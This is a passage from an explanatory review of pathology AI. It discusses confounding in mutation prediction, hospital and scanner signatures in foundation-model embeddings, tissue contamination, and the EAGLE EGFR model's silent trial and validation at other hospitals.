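None of the reviewers asked whether stratifying by grade might remove legitimate signal. The protein made by TP53 normally helps to stop damaged cells from dividing, so losing it may help a tumour to become high-grade. If it does, high grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and a model that uses grade is using the mutation's effect on the tissue. Grade is then a mediator, a step on the path from the mutation to the image. It is a confounder only if something else causes both the high grade and the mutation.

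Stratifying by grade lowers the AUROC of a model that relies on grade to predict a mutation, whether or not the mutation caused the high grade. Suppose that 80 of 100 mutated tumours are high-grade, compared with 20 of 100 unmutated ones. A model that detects only grade has an AUROC of 0.80 overall and 0.50 within each grade. The drop shows that the model depends on grade, but not why grade and the mutation are associated.

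Stratification can even make an uninformative feature look misleading. In a hypothetical example, a tumour becomes high-grade if it has a TP53 mutation, another defect or both, and each occurs independently in half of all tumours. Every high-grade tumour without the TP53 mutation then has the other defect, but only half of the mutated ones do. A model that detects only the other defect would have an AUROC of 0.50 for predicting the mutation across all tumours, but 0.25 among high-grade ones. A similar effect might have contributed to the score of 0.36 in CPTAC, though there is no direct evidence of this.

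The same ambiguity affects Xu and colleagues' attempt to show that BRAVE had learned real biology. Its TP53 score rose with the number of mutations in the tumour and the extent of damage to its chromosomes (correlations of about 0.33 to 0.43). They see this as a sign that BRAVE detects the consequences of losing TP53, but Dawood and colleagues treat the number of mutations as a possible confounder and stratify by it. Such a correlation would appear under either interpretation.

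Gustav and colleagues disagree with the confounder interpretation for colorectal cancer. They call the appearance of MSI tumours "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that MSI and its accompanying mutations jointly shape the tissue. They also suspect that this dominant appearance hides subtler signs of individual mutations. In microsatellite-stable tumours, for instance, their pathologists noticed small clusters of cancer cells breaking away from the tumour's edge, which may indicate BRAF mutations.

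This disagreement matters less than it seems for a doctor choosing a drug. Even if BRAF mutations help produce the typical MSI appearance, some tumours with that appearance have no BRAF mutation, and the doctor needs to know which ones. Both research groups found that BRAF predictions became less reliable when MSI and stable tumours were considered separately.

Even a feature that a mutation causes can be an unreliable sign of the mutation if it also has other causes. In the example with 80 and 20 high-grade tumours, suppose that other causes of high grade are more common at a new hospital, so that 60 of 100 unmutated tumours there are high-grade. The mutation still has the same effect on tissue, and 80% of mutated tumours are still high-grade. But the model's specificity falls from 80% to 40% and its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.60.

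The stratified results are strong evidence that these models work better for some patients than for others. They are weaker evidence that grade is a confounder, because slides and mutation tests alone can't show what made a tumour high-grade. Laboratory experiments that switch off a gene and observe the tissue could help identify the cause.

Stratification can also miss a shortcut. In the AstraZeneca paper *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026), Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues accept that models rely on features linked to the biomarker, but argue that stratification detects only confounders researchers already know about. Even a known confounder may be impossible to test if too few patients have the necessary combination of features. In Gustav and colleagues' test set, only three stable tumours had a BMPR2 mutation, far too few for a meaningful AUROC.

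### Triage with confirmatory testing

One reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction of ER status that is 90% accurate when a standard antibody stain can measure the receptor directly. Dawood and colleagues agreed that current models should not replace laboratory tests. They suggest using the models for triage, where the model selects patients for a laboratory test and the test result determines treatment. They also suggest using them when there is too little tissue for more tests, and in research, such as choosing which samples in a large collection merit expensive analysis.

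Triage can work even if the model uses correlated biology. In the invented colorectal example, sequencing all 1,000 patients would take about seven tests for each BRAF mutation found. If the hospital sequenced only the 200 patients whose tumours appear to have MSI, it would find 100 mutations, or one for every two tests. The sequencing would also correct the model's 100 false positives before anyone received the wrong drug.

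But confirmatory testing cannot correct false negatives, because patients the model rules out never get the test. Here the model rules out all 40 patients with a BRAF mutation and a stable tumour. The BRAF result may matter most for these patients, since they would not qualify for immunotherapy on the basis of MSI.

Xu and colleagues used real data from TCGA to simulate triage for TP53 testing. They assumed that a hospital could afford to test 20% of its breast cancer patients. If it chose them by clinical features alone, 68.1% of those tested would have a TP53 mutation. Adding BRAVE's score raised this to 78.7%.

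They then set thresholds in TCGA, based on BRAVE alone, and applied them to patients in CPTAC. The threshold meant to select 20% of patients selected 20.4%, and 63.6% of them had a mutation. Judging by the paper's figures, this would find only about 36% of all the mutations. The threshold meant to select 30% selected 56.5%. It found 92.3% of the mutations, but a laboratory that had planned for 30% would have had to run almost twice as many tests as it expected.

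One reviewer asked Dawood and colleagues how accurate a model must be before it changes a patient's care. They declined to name a minimum AUROC because the answer depends on how common the biomarker is and what harm each kind of error causes. For triage, they require performance that is safe for that use and consistent across grades and mutation counts. They also recommend cautious thresholds and continued monitoring after a hospital starts using the model. For BRAF, a hospital would need to know the sensitivity among stable tumours, which could be very low even when the overall figure is not. Dawood and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose the stratifying features in advance and recruit enough patients for each subgroup.

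## Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

The TITAN classifiers still depended on tumour grade, so using a large foundation model did not stop biomarker predictions from relying on correlated biology. Foundation models have not eliminated technical shortcuts either, even though training on up to several million slides with many different stains might have taught them to ignore staining. The embeddings of nearly every model tested in the benchmarks contain traces of the hospital or scanner, but these traces are much more prominent in some models than in others.

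### Why training without labels records the stain

Most pathology foundation models learn by self-supervision, which means they learn from the images themselves rather than from pathologists' labels. In outline, a popular method called DINOv2 makes several altered views of one tile by cropping it, flipping it and shifting its colours. Two copies of the network process different views, and training adjusts the first copy until its output matches the second's. The second copy is a slowly changing running average of the first. The method also keeps the outputs varied, because otherwise the network could match every pair by giving all tiles the same output. The network is also trained to infer the content of hidden parts of a tile from the parts that remain visible.

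An embedding does well at this task if it records features that the views of one tile share and other tiles lack. Crowded nuclei are such a feature, but so is a purple tint, because every crop of a purple tile is purple. The procedure does not distinguish medically relevant features, such as the nuclei, from incidental effects of laboratory processing, such as the tint. The colour shifts make the network less likely to rely on an exact hue, but they do less to prevent it from relying on differences in section thickness, focus or compression.

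After pre-training, developers usually freeze the model, and other researchers train small classifiers on its embeddings. *HERO* (2026), which presents a foundation model for oncology, warns that every downstream model inherits the centre, scanner and stain information in the embeddings.

Pooling the tiles does not remove the hospital signature. Averaging thousands of embeddings smooths out the differences between tiles, but the whole slide has the same stain, so the signature may be easier to detect in the average than in any single tile.

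### Reading the hospital and relying on it

Studies of these models make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an embedding can reveal which hospital an image came from. The second is that a classifier trained for a medical task relies on that information.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first, *h₁*, rises with the density of lymphocytes, and the second, *h₂*, rises with the purpleness of the stain. A simple classifier computes

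score = *w₁h₁* + *w₂h₂*

and calls the slide positive if the score is above some threshold. One hospital's stain is purpler, which raises *h₂* by 3 on all its slides, so anyone can identify the hospital from *h₂*. A classifier with weights of 2 and 0 ignores the tint completely. If the weights are 2 and 0.5, every slide from that hospital gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, whatever the tissue looks like.

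The extra points do not change the AUROC within that hospital, but a threshold chosen elsewhere will now classify too many of its patients as positive.

In real embeddings, no single coordinate encodes the stain. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, think the directions that represent the hospital are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to those that represent biology. If so, a classifier that picks up the biology will usually pick up some of the stain too. They also consider the objection that a model should represent the hospital, because self-supervised methods are meant to capture any difference between images. They reply that trying to remove the hospital information afterwards will probably disturb medical information as well, since hospitals treat different patients.

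### The nearest 50 neighbours

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 tiles from TCGA. The tiles came from five contributors and five cancers (breast, colon, liver, squamous lung and stomach). Not every contributor had supplied slides for every cancer, so there were 20 combinations. For each one, the researchers took ten slides at random and ten tiles from each slide.

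They then found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings to each tile, and defined a robustness index over the whole set:

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

If a tile has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own hospital, the ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. The two counts can overlap because a neighbour may share both. A ratio above 1 means cancer type shapes the neighbourhood more than the hospital does.

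The researchers also trained a logistic regression on the embeddings to predict the hospital, and another to predict the cancer type. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy for hospital | Accuracy for cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 93.2% | 72.7% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
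| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |

Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, yet a classifier could identify the hospital from its embeddings more accurately than from those of its predecessor, Virchow. Both accuracies are for a shortened version of the embeddings. The two findings are compatible because the index measures which cue dominates among close neighbours, and a trained classifier can identify the hospital even when the hospital has only a small influence on the distances between embeddings.

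Even an embedding made of random numbers would have an index of about 1, because two tiles chosen at random from this set have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and a 21% chance of sharing a hospital. Neighbours from the same slide count towards both totals, so they move the ratio closer to 1. If 9 of the 50 neighbours in the example came from the tile's own slide, leaving them out would lower the ratio from 0.75 to 21/31, or about 0.68.

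Models that identified cancer type more accurately also tended to identify the hospital more accurately. De Jong and colleagues ask whether the models use hospital cues to recognise the cancer. As with KimiaNet, though, some embeddings may just record more detail of every kind, which would improve both accuracies.

### Where the wrong votes come from

To find out whether the hospital signatures in the embeddings cause errors, de Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a tile to the most common class among its closest neighbours. When it misclassifies a tile, the tiles responsible are easy to find because they are the neighbours that belong to the wrong class.

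Suppose the classifier mistakes a breast tile from Memorial Sloan Kettering for colon. The researchers count how many of the colon tiles that voted for this answer also came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, and call these same-centre confounders. The analysis covered only breast and colon, the two cancers with equal numbers of tiles from all five contributors. If the hospital made no difference, 20% of the tiles that voted for the wrong answer would therefore come from the misclassified tile's own hospital.

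The share was above 20% for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital more than 95% of the time. This is evidence of reliance on hospital signatures, because the classifier's wrong answers came directly from those neighbours.

However, a nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to adjust, so unlike most biomarker models, it cannot learn to ignore the stain. De Jong and colleagues therefore also tested a logistic regression, and found that it more often misclassified the tiles that the nearest-neighbour classifier had got wrong because of the hospital. This is weaker evidence, because both classifiers could misclassify a tile of nondescript connective tissue without the hospital having caused the logistic regression's mistake.

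### PathoROB

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen then joined researchers in Berlin to build a larger benchmark, PathoROB. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 20 foundation models on four datasets covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Nature Communications published the study in June 2026. BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes involved, puts the number of tiles at around 100,000.

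The researchers balanced the datasets to compare biological and hospital information fairly. A simple classifier could still identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. This shows that the embeddings contain hospital information, but it does not establish BIFOLD's introductory claim that models "can secretly rely on the hospital".

PathoROB has its own robustness index, which leaves out neighbours that share both the class and the hospital, as well as those that share neither. It uses only the neighbours for which the two cues disagree:

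PathoROB index = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is the number of neighbours with the same class from a different hospital, and *B* is the number with a different class from the same hospital. In the earlier example, suppose that 25 neighbours share both the cancer type and the hospital. Then *A* is 30 − 25 = 5 and *B* is 40 − 25 = 15, so the PathoROB index is 5/20 = 0.25, compared with 0.75 on the older measure.

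The new index runs from 0 to 1, and a neighbourhood that scores 1 on the old ratio scores 0.5 on the new index, so the scores are not interchangeable. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites PathoROB scores of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models. A reader who mistook these for the 2025 ratio would wrongly conclude that the hospital dominated in all of them.

PathoROB's two other metrics measure the effects of hospital signatures. The clustering score groups the tiles without using labels, then compares how well the groups match the biological classes with how well they match the hospitals. The average performance drop measures how much accuracy classifiers lose as class and hospital become more strongly correlated in the training data. One of the datasets suits this test well because it contains 94 different sets of two classes at two hospitals.

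The performance drop is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the hospital signature, because changing the association between hospital and label would make little difference to a classifier that ignored the hospital. Kömen and colleagues found that less robust embeddings could lead to major diagnostic errors. BIFOLD describes a case in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. This single example does not show how often such errors would happen in practice.

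PathoROB includes lymph-node tiles from Radboud and Utrecht in the Camelyon collection, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the Utrecht tiles are markedly more purple. When mapped, Phikon-v2's embeddings separate first by hospital, while Virchow2's separate first into tumour and normal tissue, then by hospital.

### Does more training data help?

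*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between a model's training set size and its robustness. This is fairly strong but leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Phikon-v2, trained on about 58,000 slides, and Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million, fit the pattern. Virchow fits it less well because it scored only 0.93 on the 2025 index despite being trained on 1.5 million slides, far more than many other models.

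The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of diversity. A developer who collects more slides usually collects them from more laboratories and scanners, and BIFOLD credits the best results to larger models trained on more diverse data. Ten thousand more slides from one hospital might barely reduce a model's sensitivity to other hospitals' stains.

Models trained on images with accompanying text also did well on PathoROB. One possible reason is that a caption usually describes the tissue and seldom mentions the stain's tint, so matching images to captions rewards a network for recording biology. The images also tend to come from many sources.

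### The same glass on different scanners

Like Schmitt and colleagues, later researchers scanned the same slides on several machines to separate the scanner's effect from those of staining and patients.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, did this with 323 lung cancer specimens and six scanners. They work for Lunit, a South Korean medical AI company. Using embeddings from five foundation models, they trained classifiers on TCGA and CPTAC to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene whose mutations guide the choice of lung cancer drugs. They tested the classifiers on 224 of the specimens.

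For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the scores across scanners by the absolute value of their average, and then averaged this ratio over all specimens. If the scores did not depend on the scanner, the result would be 0. The average ratio was lowest for H-Optimus-0, at 0.324, and highest for Prov-GigaPath, at 0.450. H-Optimus-0 also had the best AUROC for the mutation, 0.821, compared with 0.733 to 0.744 for the other four models.

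The average ratio of 0.4 is hard to convert into a number of patients, and the published figures do not show how many would get a different result on another scanner. The scores are logits, which are positive when the predicted probability is above 50% and negative when it is below. If a specimen's scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.4, and the probability typically varies between about 65% and 80%. If they average 0.2 with the same standard deviation, the ratio is 2, and some scanners will probably give a positive result and others a negative one. A few borderline specimens can therefore raise the average ratio a lot.

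Carloni and colleagues also plotted the slide embeddings in two dimensions. Most models' plots had a separate cluster for each scanner. UNI's did not, even though its predictions varied by 0.401, more than those of Phikon or H-Optimus-0. A two-dimensional plot of an embedding with a thousand numbers can easily leave out a direction that a classifier uses.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners, two of which were the same model, and compared 13 foundation models and a network trained on everyday photographs.

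They first examined the embeddings without training a classifier. They took a slide's average embedding from one scanner and looked for the most similar of the 384 average embeddings from another. If the scanner made no difference, each slide would match itself. They also checked whether slides that were close together on one scanner stayed close on another. In most models, changing the scanner substantially disrupted both the matches and which slides were close together.

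The researchers then trained classifiers on TCGA to predict ER, two other receptors and tumour grade, and applied them to the Stockholm slides. The AUROCs were mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. We would expect this from the two-number example if changing the scanner adds about the same amount to every slide's score.

Differences between scanners can change a tumour's predicted ER status. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a tumour a 45% probability of being ER-positive on one scanner, and switching to a second scanner adds 0.5 to every logit. The probability rises to 57%, which changes the result from negative to positive at a 50% threshold.

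None of the models was reliably robust, and robustness did not depend simply on training set size, model size or how new the model was. This qualifies PathoROB's correlation but doesn't contradict it, because a general tendency can have many exceptions. Thiringer and colleagues agree with PathoROB that models trained with text seem to have an advantage, but those models were not among the best at predicting receptors and grade.

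The scanner experiments show that the choice of scanner affects a classifier's output, but not that the classifier learned a shortcut in training, such as treating one scanner's images as a sign of an EGFR mutation. The shift may instead be a side effect of weights that mainly capture biology. The cause makes no difference to the patient with the borderline result, but a developer would need to know it to choose a remedy.

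*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, reports more optimistic results. It tested seven models in controlled staining and scanning experiments and found "encouraging robustness", particularly in UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN. The results were best when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Thiringer and colleagues point out that this study mainly measured accuracy. A shift in probability changes accuracy only when it moves a case across the decision threshold, so the two studies may be describing similar behaviour.

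### Recognising slides from a single hospital

Some of what looks like a hospital's signature may belong to individual slides. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* tests for this with nine prostate biopsy slides from nine patients, all from Radboud. Annotators labelled each tile as benign or as one of three Gleason patterns, which describe how far the glands have lost their normal structure. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 often determines whether a patient needs treatment or only monitoring.

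The benchmark compared seven foundation models. A classifier could identify the slide from a tile's embedding with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Between 55% and 64% of a tile's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide. Since all the slides came from one hospital, differences between hospitals can't explain these results.

Slide signatures could also have inflated de Jong and colleagues' figures for how well models recognise hospitals. They took ten tiles from each slide and do not report keeping all ten in the same cross-validation fold, so tiles from one slide may have appeared in both the training and test data. Bussola and colleagues showed how much this kind of leakage can raise a score.

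*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* then measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the Gleason pattern. When the training and test tiles came from the same slide, accuracy was between 71.5% and 79.6%. On a slide absent from the training data, it was between 47.2% and 59.7%. The benchmark treats the gap as a measure of how much slide signatures interfere. (It gives Virchow2's gap as 20.2 percentage points, but the accuracies it reports for that model differ by 24.6.)

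The mix of patterns on each slide probably accounts for part of the gap. Judging by the published tile counts, always guessing a slide's most common pattern would be right about 55% of the time. That pattern isn't known for a new slide, and always guessing pattern 4, the most frequent overall, would be right about 46% of the time. Neither rule uses the images, yet their accuracy differs by nine points. The second rule also does almost as well on new slides as Virchow2 and Phikon-v2, which both scored 47.2%. The benchmark has only nine slides, too few to rank the models reliably.

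HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, had the most recognisable slides (90.3%) and also the highest accuracy on new ones (59.7%). An embedding with a strong signature can evidently still support better predictions on unfamiliar slides than embeddings with weaker signatures.

### Scores of newer models

Developers have begun to report PathoROB scores for their own models. The open-weight model GenBio-PathFM is one example, according to BIFOLD. Another is Atlas 2, which the Berlin company Aignostics released in January 2026 with the Mayo Clinic. Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas 2*, describe training it on 5.5 million slides from the Mayo Clinic and two German university hospitals. They compared it with several earlier models on three of PathoROB's datasets:

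| Model | Camelyon lymph nodes | TCGA | Oesophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 2 | 0.940 | 0.879 | 0.964 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.705 | 0.812 | 0.918 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| UNI | 0.145 | 0.747 | 0.902 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 |

The average robustness score is 0.93 for Atlas 2 and 0.86 for Virchow2, and about two-thirds of that difference comes from Camelyon. UNI's results depend even more on the dataset. It appears to group tissue almost entirely by hospital on Camelyon but does nearly as well as Virchow2 on oesophageal cancer. On TCGA, even Phikon-v2 scores above 0.5, the point at which biology starts to dominate, although it fell well short of the equivalent point in de Jong and colleagues' test, which used different TCGA tiles and classes. A single robustness score is therefore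 of little use for judging a model unless the dataset is named.

A small model can score well. Atlas 2-S has 22 million parameters, about 1% as many as Atlas 2, and its average score is 0.87. However, Aignostics trained it to reproduce Atlas 2's outputs, so its training still depended on a large model.

Aignostics has an interest in these results. Five of PathoROB's authors (Alber, Dippel, Ruff, Klauschen and Müller) also co-wrote the Atlas 2 paper, which lists the first three as working for the company. De Jong joined Aignostics after doing the research for the 2025 study. People connected with Atlas 2 therefore helped design the benchmark on which it leads. The benchmark's data and code are public, so other groups can check the scores of any model they can run.

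Atlas 2 also did well on Plismbench, a test from a different group that measures whether embeddings stay the same across scanners and stains. It scored 64.5 out of 100, compared with 52.2 for H-Optimus-0 and 46.4 for Virchow2. This makes it less likely that Atlas 2's high PathoROB scores merely reflect that benchmark's design, but Aignostics ran both evaluations itself.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the company Waiv reports that the average PathoROB index of ten foundation models rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after it applied its own correction method.

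PathoROB and Plismbench score individual tiles, whereas a biomarker classifier pools thousands of them. *HERO* notes that the field still lacks tests of slide-level robustness on real prognostic and predictive tasks across institutions. Until such tests exist, a hospital cannot tell from a model's robustness index how many of its patients' MSI or ER results would change with a new scanner.

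## Performance in clinical use and across patient groups

Researchers usually assemble a benchmark from past cases, so they already know every patient's diagnosis and can discard poor slides. A hospital has to run the model on whatever slides its laboratory produces, with its own scanner and mix of patients, and choose a threshold before the diagnoses are known. Several studies have measured how much these differences matter, including one that used slides made after the model was finished.

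### Tissue from another patient

Slides sometimes carry tissue that does not belong to the patient. A fragment may cling to a badly cleaned tool, or drift between sections in the water bath technicians use to mount them on glass. Earlier surveys found such contaminants on up to 3% of slides, averaging about 1 square millimetre in size, according to Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*. Only 0.4% of the contaminants seemed highly likely to cause a misdiagnosis, but a hospital that makes a million slides a year, as theirs does, could expect 30,000 contaminated slides, including 120 with a high risk of misdiagnosis.

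Pathologists learn early in their training to recognise and ignore stray tissue. A model trained only on placentas has had little chance to learn to recognise a stray piece of prostate or to ignore it.

To measure the effect, Irmakci and colleagues trained three models on placentas and one on prostate biopsies. They then digitally added tiles from slides of other organs to each patient's tiles. They kept all of the patient's own tiles, so the information needed for the right answer was still there. In this table, 1% means one foreign tile for every 100 of the patient's own.

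| Model's task | Added tissue | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect damaged placental arteries | 1% prostate | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Estimate the age of the pregnancy | 5% bladder | Average error | 1.66 weeks | 2.37 weeks |
| Estimate the age of the pregnancy | 10% bladder | Average error | 1.66 weeks | 3.36 weeks |
| Classify placental lesions | 20% blood | Slides wrongly labelled as blood clots | 4 | 26.5 |

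(The preprint's abstract attributes the 2.37-week error to 10% bladder tissue, but its results section gives 5%.)

Summary scores did not reflect some of the errors caused by contamination. With 30% bladder tissue, estimates of gestational age were off by almost seven weeks on average, yet R², a measure of fit, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. Irmakci and colleagues explain that the contaminant shifted the estimates but left the pregnancies in nearly the right order. AUROC is also unaffected when every score shifts together. In the lesion model, balanced accuracy fell only from 0.894 to 0.891, while the number of false clot detections rose more than sixfold.

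In the most striking result, bladder tiles covering just 0.033 square millimetres made the prostate model call 97% of cancer-free biopsies cancerous. This was close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked tiles to which the model gave high attention. The bladder tissue also came from a tumour, so the model arguably detected cancer correctly and erred only in attributing it to the wrong patient.

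All four models used feature extractors trained on everyday photographs, so a current foundation model might be less affected by contaminants. Each contaminant also came from a single slide. The experiment tested the effect of unfamiliar tissue and did not look for shortcuts, but it gives another reason to be careful with attention maps, since the models often assigned more attention to foreign tiles than to the patient's own.

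Contamination can also differ systematically between hospitals. Biopsy needles that reach the prostate through the rectum may pick up bowel tissue, and those that go through the skin behind the scrotum may pick up skin. A hospital's choice of biopsy route could therefore become part of its site signature.

### A silent trial in lung cancer

The strongest evidence that a biomarker model can work in practice comes from EAGLE, which uses pathology slides to predict EGFR mutations in lung adenocarcinoma, the most common form of lung cancer. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes why it was developed. Patients with an EGFR mutation should get a drug that targets it as their first treatment. Sequencing finds the mutations reliably but takes two to three weeks, so Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York also runs a rapid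 genetic test, which takes about two days. The rapid test misses some mutations. It also uses up tissue, and lung biopsies are so small that there may not be enough left to sequence. EAGLE is meant to spare patients the rapid test when its prediction is clear enough, though sequencing would still follow.

The developers built EAGLE by fine-tuning the foundation model Prov-GigaPath, adjusting both the feature extractor and the layers that pool its embeddings. They used 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering and included everything from the routine workflow. They tested EAGLE on other slides from the same hospital and on four outside collections.

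| Test | Slides | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, held-out slides | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York (original scans) | 294 | 0.870 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Sweden | 95 | 0.772 |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, silent trial | 197 | 0.890 |

The paper's headline external result is an AUROC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides. That total includes 984 distinct slides, because most of the Mount Sinai slides are counted three times, once for each scanner. The two European hospitals had the lowest scores, though their samples are small.

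EAGLE did better on slides with more tissue, and much better on primary tumours in the lung (0.90 on the held-out slides) than on metastases elsewhere in the body (0.75). The developers therefore limited the trial's analysis to primary tumours, which made up 197 of the 315 cases that EAGLE processed.

The trial was silent, meaning that EAGLE ran on new patients as they arrived but nobody used its output to treat them. It lasted from May to August 2024. EAGLE gives each tumour a score between 0 and 1. In the proposed workflow, a score below a lower threshold counts as negative, a score above an upper threshold counts as positive, and only patients with scores in between get the rapid test. The developers chose three pairs of thresholds using earlier patients and kept them fixed for the trial. In the next table, the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients called negative who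 have no mutation, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those called positive who have one. Both describe the whole workflow, including the rapid tests.

| Thresholds | Rapid tests avoided, earlier patients | Rapid tests avoided, silent trial | NPV, silent trial | PPV, silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 25% | 18% | 97.1% | 100% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 39% | 37% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
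| 0.038 and 0.995 | 43% | 43% | 96.3% | 98.4% |

When the hospital gave every patient the rapid test, the test's NPV was 95.4% and its PPV was 98.8%. With the third pair of thresholds, about 85 of the 197 patients could have skipped the test with no obvious loss of accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the NPV is 93.0% to 99.2%, so a small loss is still possible. EAGLE's result was ready a median of 44 minutes after the sample reached the molecular laboratory.

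The EAGLE trial is much better evidence than a retrospective AUROC because it tested fixed thresholds on future patients. But it took place at the hospital that had supplied all the fine-tuning slides. It shows that EAGLE kept working over time, and provides little evidence about whether the same thresholds would work on another hospital's slides.

### What the EAGLE study tested

Campanella and colleagues also checked several possible causes of failure, including differences between scanners. They compared 224 Mount Sinai slides scanned on three machines. Scores from different machines correlated at 0.83 to 0.94, and the AUROC hardly changed. These are good results, especially as Prov-GigaPath had the most scanner-dependent EGFR scores in Carloni and colleagues' comparison. However, a correlation barely changes when all slides' scores shift alike, and EAGLE's thresholds are so close to 0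 and 1 that small shifts could matter. If a new scanner lowered every logit by 0.5, a tumour that had scored 0.05 would score 0.03, fall below the third pair's lower threshold, and count as negative without a rapid test.

Removing slides with artefacts from TCGA, one artefact type at a time, left EAGLE's AUROC stable. Removing the slides whose artefacts hid the tissue most severely raised it from 0.860 to 0.918. EAGLE may not be unusually sensitive to any one type of artefact, but severely obscured slides reduce its accuracy.

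None of these checks can show whether EAGLE detects the EGFR mutation itself or something that accompanies it. The developers would have had to stratify the results by possible confounders, such as growth pattern or the patient's smoking history, to find out. The reported results divide tumours by EGFR variant, specimen site, amount of tissue, scanner and artefact.

When EAGLE gave a high score to a tumour without an EGFR mutation, the tumour usually had a related alteration, for example in the genes ERBB2, MET or ROS1. Campanella and colleagues interpret this as a sign that similar mutations produce similar-looking tumours. EAGLE may therefore have learned the appearance of a whole family of lung cancers, which would be correlated with EGFR mutations but not specific to them.

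False positives matter less for EAGLE's intended use than they would for a model used to choose the drug, because sequencing would correct them. False negatives are more of a concern. The developers suggest that hospitals without a rapid test could start chemotherapy or immunotherapy earlier when EAGLE's result is negative, but a patient with a missed mutation would then begin the wrong treatment while waiting for sequencing.

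### The same model at other hospitals

The developers released EAGLE's code, so others could test it. In *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,759 patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 339 from a European trial called TNM-I. They also tested DeepGEM, another EGFR model, whose published AUROC was around 0.85. They had first run both models on TCGA and reproduced the published results, which makes a software setup error unlikely.

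EAGLE scored 0.83 in Boston and 0.81 in the European trial. About 40% of the Boston slides did not come from the primary tumour, so the fair comparison is with EAGLE's overall internal score of 0.847, which is only slightly higher. DeepGEM scored 0.68 in Boston and 0.75 in the European trial. Rakaee and colleagues credit EAGLE's advantage to fine-tuning, since DeepGEM leaves its feature extractor unchanged. That is plausible, but the two models were also trained on different data, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the advantage comes from fine-tuning.

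The AUROC held up well elsewhere, but it is less clear that the thresholds did. Rakaee and colleagues used EAGLE's two-threshold rule with cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.95, while the upper thresholds in the silent trial were all at least 0.995. The workflow avoided 57% of rapid tests, with an NPV of 95% and a PPV of 97%, and they conclude that the strategy "translated well". That may be true of the two-threshold rule, but the study did not test the New York thresholds in Boston.

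The NPV also looks better than it should because three-quarters of the Boston patients had no EGFR mutation. The workflow's sensitivity was 84%, so it missed about 70 of the 432 patients who had one. The rapid test alone had a sensitivity of 92% at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

A change in the mutation rate would alter the NPV even if the model worked exactly as before. EGFR mutations were present in 12% of the TCGA patients in this study, 15% of those in the European trial and 25% of those in Boston. Among the Boston patients of Asian ancestry, the rate was 63%. This is what happens to a workflow with a fixed sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 99%:

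| Patients with the mutation | Negative results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 12% | 2% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 63% | 22% |

A hospital where most patients have the mutation could not rely on a negative result that would be acceptable in Boston.

One of BRAVE's thresholds erred in the other direction, selecting almost twice as many patients for TP53 testing as intended. Both examples suggest that a hospital should check a model's thresholds on its own patients before using them, even if the model matches its published AUROC on those patients.

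### Accuracy in different patient groups

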